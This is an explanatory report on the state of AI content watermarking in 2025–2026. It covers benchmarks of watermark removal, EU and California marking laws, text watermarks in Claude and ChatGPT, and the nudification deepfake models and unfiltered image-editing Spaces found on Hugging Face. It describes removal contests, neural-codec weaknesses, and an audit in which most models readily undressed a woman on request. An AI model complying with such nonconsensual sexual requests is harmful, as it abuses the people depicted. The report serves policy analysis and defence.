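The largest comparison of image watermarks is *WARP*, a benchmark by Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026). They tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of damage, from ordinary compression and cropping to methods designed to remove marks. They used 1,000 pictures from each of two standard collections and produced more than 2.8 million processed images.

In a separate experiment, they added a second watermark to pictures that already had one. Some marks that withstood ordinary edits well were highly vulnerable to this. Even without an attacker, if one company's tool generates a picture and another company's tool edits it, the second company's mark could wipe out the first.

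At the 2025 workshop, Furong Huang of the University of Maryland presented results from an image watermark removal contest in which the top teams removed up to 96% of the marks. The contestants were skilled and trying to win, so the result is a reasonable guide to what a determined forger could do but a poor guide to what happens when someone posts a picture online. Huang described double watermarking as a strong mitigation, but Abud and colleagues' results suggest that anyone trying it would have to choose two marks that can coexist.

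Audio marks have similar problems. *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025) covers 22 methods. The researchers rebuilt nine of them from open code and tested them on three public datasets. None withstood every distortion. This is a demanding standard, since a mark that fails under one unusual distortion may still work on most recordings.

The 2024 post praised AudioSeal, a speech watermark, as robust to many types of editing. In the tests for *NeuMark* (2026), AudioSeal remained highly competitive under conventional audio processing, but its performance fell severely when a neural codec had rebuilt the recording. A neural codec is an AI system that compresses sound into a compact code and then regenerates the sound from it. A plausible explanation for the drop is that such a codec keeps what matters to a listener, while AudioSeal's mark is designed to be inaudible.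 *NeuMark* promotes a rival watermark built to survive these codecs, so the test conditions suited its own method. The weakness is still relevant to any service that compresses speech with neural codecs.

### Few image generators used any mark

Even a robust watermark helps only if image generators apply it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, one of "a PhD student" and one that was clearly a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then looked for visible labels, ran the available detection tools, and read the documentation and any public code.

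| Type of image generator | Number tested | With a machine-readable mark | With a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App uses another company's model through an online connection | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or Space on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App uses another developer's model under its own brand | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **50** | **19 (38%)** | **9 (18%)** |

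Twelve of the 19 used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark; Google's Gemini used both. Only four of the 50 (8%) always showed a visible label. The other five with labels let users remove them, such as by paying for a subscription. Rijsbosch and colleagues may have missed marks that companies didn't disclose, so the true share of systems with machine-readable marks could be higher.

The Hugging Face sample consisted of five of the most downloaded image models that visitors could try on their Hub pages, and five trending Spaces. None of the models produced a detectable mark on the Hub. One Space added metadata, and another had an invisible watermark in some of its images. Many of the original developers marked images on their own platforms, but those marks didn't carry over to the Hub. A year after the 2024 post, good marking tools were available on Hugging Face, but most of its popular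 image generators didn't use them.

Most of the apps that named their model relied on Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which both develop open-weight image models. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that if such developers built robust marks into their models, users would have to make an effort to remove a mark rather than to add one. They think platforms such as Hugging Face could help enforce this.

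### Visible marks with one command

Hugging Face's *Visible Watermarking with Gradio*, published on 15 September 2025, introduced watermark settings meant to make marking easier in Gradio, the company's library for building apps such as Spaces. By adding one setting, a developer can have Gradio place a picture, such as a logo, on top of a generated image or video. The mark can also be a QR code that links to more information about the content.

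For chatbots, the developer supplies a line of text, which Gradio adds whenever a user copies an answer. Cao (2025), in *Watermarking for AI Content Detection*, had called visible marks impractical for text and audio. Gradio partly gets around this by leaving the conversation unmarked and labeling only the copied text. The user can still delete the line after pasting it. The post offers no equivalent for audio.

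Hugging Face favours visible marks because people need to know what is real, and synthetic images and videos have become too realistic to identify by eye. Readers can see a visible label without any software, so it avoids the detector problems that the 2024 post described. But it is easier to remove than a good hidden mark, because anyone can see where it is and crop it out. It therefore suits the honest users Mitchell had in mind in 2023.

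Gradio adds no watermark by default, so developers who want to label their output have to supply the label.

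## 2026: marking becomes a legal duty, and the Hub is criticised over deepfakes

On 2 August 2026, marking AI output became a legal duty in the European Union. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as AI-made. Article 50(4) requires "deployers", the people and organisations that use such systems, to disclose that the content is AI-made when they publish a deepfake, or an AI-written text on a matter of public interest for which no human reviewer has taken editorial responsibility.

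Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to a question-and-answer page on the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but it doesn't specify a technique. Independent experts supplied the detail in the Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the law, while other companies must convince national authorities that their own measures are adequate.

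### What the Code asks for

For images, audio and video, the European Commission's Code requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark because, according to its drafters, no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements. Truepic and Steg.AI had demonstrated the same combination on the Hub in October 2023, and "AI Watermarking 101" pointed readers to it as one of several options.

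The marks must survive ordinary handling, including compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. Companies must also test them against deliberate removal and forgery. The Code calls for "low error rates" but sets no figure, and until accepted benchmarks exist, companies may use their own tests, which the authorities can review. This gives companies a lot of latitude, because the choice of attacks can decide whether a watermark looks robust, as the removal contest and the neural-codec tests of 2025 and 2026 showed.

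Plain text can't carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark, and only for text longer than 200 tokens. According to the Code, the watermark may be less reliable in these texts than in very long ones. The 2024 post also warned about short passages, but the subject matters too. With the green-list method, a 200-token text in which 65% of tokens are green scores about 4.2. If the subject is so factual that only 55% are green, the score drops to 1.4, which about 8% of human texts would reach. At that share, a text would need roughly 1,800 tokens to score 4.2.

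The Code therefore lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, until the technology improves. Hugging Face gave a different reason in 2024 for keeping some detectors private, which was that public ones help attackers. For images, audio and video, the Code largely sets this concern aside and requires that the general public have access to a detector, normally free of charge, if they may see the content. The Code suggests limiting the number of queries to deter attackers, but a patient attacker may not need many.

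It also addresses a limitation acknowledged in the post, that each company's detector recognises only its own marks. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They can build a shared detector, adopt a common way of passing queries between detectors, or give content a publicly readable "signpost" that shows which detector to use.

Detection that doesn't rely on marks remains optional. The drafters judged it not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Hugging Face had reached much the same conclusion two years earlier after trying such a tool on images.

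The Code makes one small concession to open-source developers. They need only say in their documentation that users shouldn't strip metadata marks, while other signatories must forbid it. Open-source developers still have to mark the output of systems they provide, and the AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50. The Code encourages but doesn't require model developers to build in watermarks, which would help everyone who makes an app from the model. Fine-tuning can erase a built-in watermark in a language model.

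### Who has to mark the output of a Space

A Space can involve one developer who trained the model, another who wrote the app, and Hugging Face, whose servers run the app. The AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether for money or free. On the most natural reading, the provider is usually the Space's author. Someone who only publishes a model's parameters may not be providing a "system". Hugging Face would be the provider of the apps it makes.

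No authority appears to have ruled on this reading. If it is right, the duty falls on many hobbyists, who may never have heard of Article 50 and whom regulators will struggle to find. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested Hugging Face models and Spaces before the law applied, and most had no machine-readable mark. An app's author may use a mark supplied by the model's developer but remains responsible for it under the Code.

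Hugging Face was not among the 266 signatories of the Code that the European Commission (2026) listed on 18 November. The list included Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, but not IMATAG, Truepic or Stability AI. The law applies equally to companies that don't sign, so Hugging Face's absence is not evidence of a breach. But being a host doesn't fully explain that absence, because suppliers of marking tools may also sign the providers' section, and Hugging Face distributes SynthID Text and Gradio's watermark settings.

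California deals with hosts more directly. Its AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer detection tools and embed disclosures of origin in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. From 1 January 2027, an amendment enacted in October 2025 will bar sites that offer generative systems for download from knowingly making available any that leave out the required disclosures. The effect on Hugging Face will depend largely on how "knowingly" is interpreted, since the Hub holds millions of models and its staff have not tried most of them.

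### Watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic began marking the output of its Claude models with those launched from 2 August 2026. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the watermark as a version of SynthID Text. Files such as PNG images get a C2PA record instead.

Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* shows that by early December the company had extended the watermark to many older models. For six of them, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings, such as "temperature", which controls how freely the model picks less likely words. Lowering the temperature leaves fewer places where the watermark can influence the choice of word.

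OpenAI followed on 5 October with a system called textGrain (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). It covers eligible users in the EU, and developers using OpenAI's API can opt in anywhere. Text an American generates with ChatGPT can therefore circulate in Europe without a watermark, so a European reader can conclude little from a missing one.

The launch is still a reversal for a company that had held back its own text watermark for years. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents it as a response to the Act and calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". OpenAI has been much more willing to mark images and audio. It announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it would add SynthID watermarks to images alongside C2PA records, and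 it extended SynthID to audio in July. Anyone can use its checker for both. If the checker finds no mark, the result is inconclusive, which is right because files easily lose their metadata.

It is hard to judge how well the text marks work in practice. Anthropic's explanation contains no detection rates. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's tests show editing can weaken its mark. An expert study for the European Commission (2026) went only as far as calling existing techniques for marking text promising.

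### Authorship, word choice and privacy

The most serious complaint concerns authorship. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted that the detector may flag a person's writing even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Anthropic replies that only the words Claude chooses carry the watermark, so light proofreading usually leaves too little to detect. It accepts that a translation is watermarked throughout and that no test can distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

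Suppose a novelist writes a story in Portuguese and has Claude translate it for an English-language competition that bans AI-written entries. Claude chooses every English word, so the detector may correctly report a strong mark. The organisers would be wrong only if they concluded that the novelist hadn't written the story. Schools could make the same mistake, and educational organisations are among those eligible for Anthropic's detector. The 2024 post warned about teachers who relied on an inaccurate detector, but even a perfectly accurate one could lead them to accuse a student wrongly.

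*AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, adds that only the company holding the key can run the test, so an accused writer cannot independently check the result. Anthropic plans to give more people access to its detector, but they would still be unable to verify its results.

The law firm also reports the criticism that watermarking makes text less precise, since a model should choose the best word rather than one that suits the watermark. This objection is weaker, because the method Anthropic chose is designed to change only the source of randomness in the model's word choice. Google's Gemini experiment is also evidence against the objection, and Anthropic says its own tests showed no effect on content, creativity or readability.

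Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key holds any information about the user, the user's organisation or the chat. The method doesn't require such information. A company could in principle give each customer a different key and so trace a text to its source. Outsiders would find it hard to rule this out, so users are relying on Anthropic's word. Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm, points out that users can't opt out. The Code gives some protection to people whose writing somebody else submits for checking, because the detector's operator must delete the text immediately afterwards.

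### Models of real people on the Hub

While companies were preparing to mark their output, Hugging Face was criticised over deepfakes, a harm that marking does little to prevent. In May 2025 Civitai, another site for sharing AI models, banned models designed to recreate real people. It cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users then copied the models to the Hub. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that the Hub hosted more than 5,000 of them, most depicting female celebrities, often under generic names that hid their purpose.

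Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent". As 404 Media noted, it does not explicitly forbid a model that can imitate a real person, and such a model produces sexual images only if someone asks for them. Treating the model and the images differently has some merit for a model of Vladimir Putin that people might use for satire, but much less for files that users moved in bulk after another site banned them because of how people used them.

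Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media. When Transformer sent it the addresses of models, it removed some but left others up, and it did not ban the accounts that had uploaded many of them. A spokeswoman encouraged people to report violations. Reporting works badly when a file's name doesn't reveal whom the model depicts. Civitai had recorded a hash of every deleted model, so Hugging Face could in principle have searched for exact copies without waiting for reports.

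### The AI Forensics audit

A year later, the European nonprofit AI Forensics audited the Spaces themselves. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes the three-part audit.

They collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task on 25 June 2026, then used a language model to look for moderation in the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% had code to check the output for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. The language model may have misread some of the code, and Spaces that pass requests to an outside service might be covered by filters there that don't appear in their own code.

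For the second part, the researchers took the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces and prompted each, in plain words, to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did. The researchers tested the models themselves, although Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, and several other accounts say they tested the Spaces. The difference is probably small in practice, because few Spaces had filters. Nine models with one request each are too few to estimate a rate for the whole Hub, but they show that a user needed no special skill. Stan adds that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

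The third part measured demand. AI Forensics put its own image-editing Spaces on the Hub, without advertising them for sexual use, and logged what people typed. Every user received an error message, and the Spaces never generated a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages:

- 73% were sexual, or about 790.
- 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women.
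- 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a minor.
- Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person such as a celebrity.

Another AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because their Spaces were not marketed as sexual, but the data don't establish that. To protect privacy, they logged no accounts or internet addresses, so nobody knows how many people made the requests. A few determined users who kept rewording their requests after each error could have pushed the share up. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The figures describe traffic to a few Spaces in one week, not the share of Hugging Face users who want such images. Even if the true share of sexual requests were a third of what they found, a popular editing Space without filters would be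 producing a lot of abuse.

### The response from officials and from Hugging Face

Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the state's service for reporting illegal online content.

In the United States, Senator Margaret Hassan sent Hugging Face's chief executive a letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) on 30 July. She asked what review a Space undergoes before it goes public, how many Spaces the company had removed, and how a person depicted in such an image can notify it. She also asked what roles Hugging Face, the Space's operator and the model's developer have in preventing misuse. A similar question arises about marking under Article 50.

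According to the letter, Hugging Face had told the magazine WIRED that it acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and that it was working on the problem. The company also said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked for answers by 20 August. Hugging Face does not seem to have published any or announced a change of policy since.

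On 5 August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) added that the group had built a prototype that automatically tests whether Spaces can make nonconsensual intimate images. This suggests that Hugging Face could occasionally test each popular image-editing Space and require a filter on any that can make them. That would take less work than inspecting every request and every picture, but it doesn't refute Hugging Face's claim, which was about that kind of inspection. Filters already exist, and most of the few Spaces with moderation used a standard checker that came with Stable Diffusion.

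### What a label can do about it

Suppose someone uploaded a colleague's holiday photo to one of these Spaces, and it returned a nude picture of her that complied fully with the marking rules, with a signed C2PA record, a robust hidden watermark and a visible label. Every viewer would know that the picture was fake, but she would still not have agreed to it, and her colleagues would still be passing it round.

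A label on a deepfake can reduce only the harm that comes from people believing the image is real. Hassan's letter mentions blackmail, for example, and a threat to send a picture to someone's family loses some of its force if the victim can prove that the picture is AI-generated. A detailed C2PA record might show that the person was clothed in the original photo. A social media site could also use watermarks to detect AI-generated nudes at upload and block them unless the person depicted had consented. That use depends on the site having a rule about consent, and users who wanted to avoid the rule would look for a tool that adds no watermark.

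The photo-protection tool PhotoGuard is the method in the 2024 post that comes closest to addressing deepfakes, but it relies on potential victims to protect their own photos. Those who build and host image generators can instead stop deepfakes from being made by refusing requests, filtering outputs or, as Civitai did, declining to host models of real people.

The EU also has a ban on "nudification" tools, which took effect on 2 December 2026, the day the grace period for marking ended. Euronews called it a first step against sexual deepfakes (*L'UE interdit les outils de « nudification »*, 2026). Stan had reported in July that the ban might miss its target, because the tools don't need to be dedicated apps and are available further upstream, on Hugging Face. But as Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, the ban also covers systems without reasonable safeguards against making such images. That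 could include a general-purpose image editor in a Space with no filter. If it does, the authorities will have to decide whether the editor's author, Hugging Face or both are responsible.
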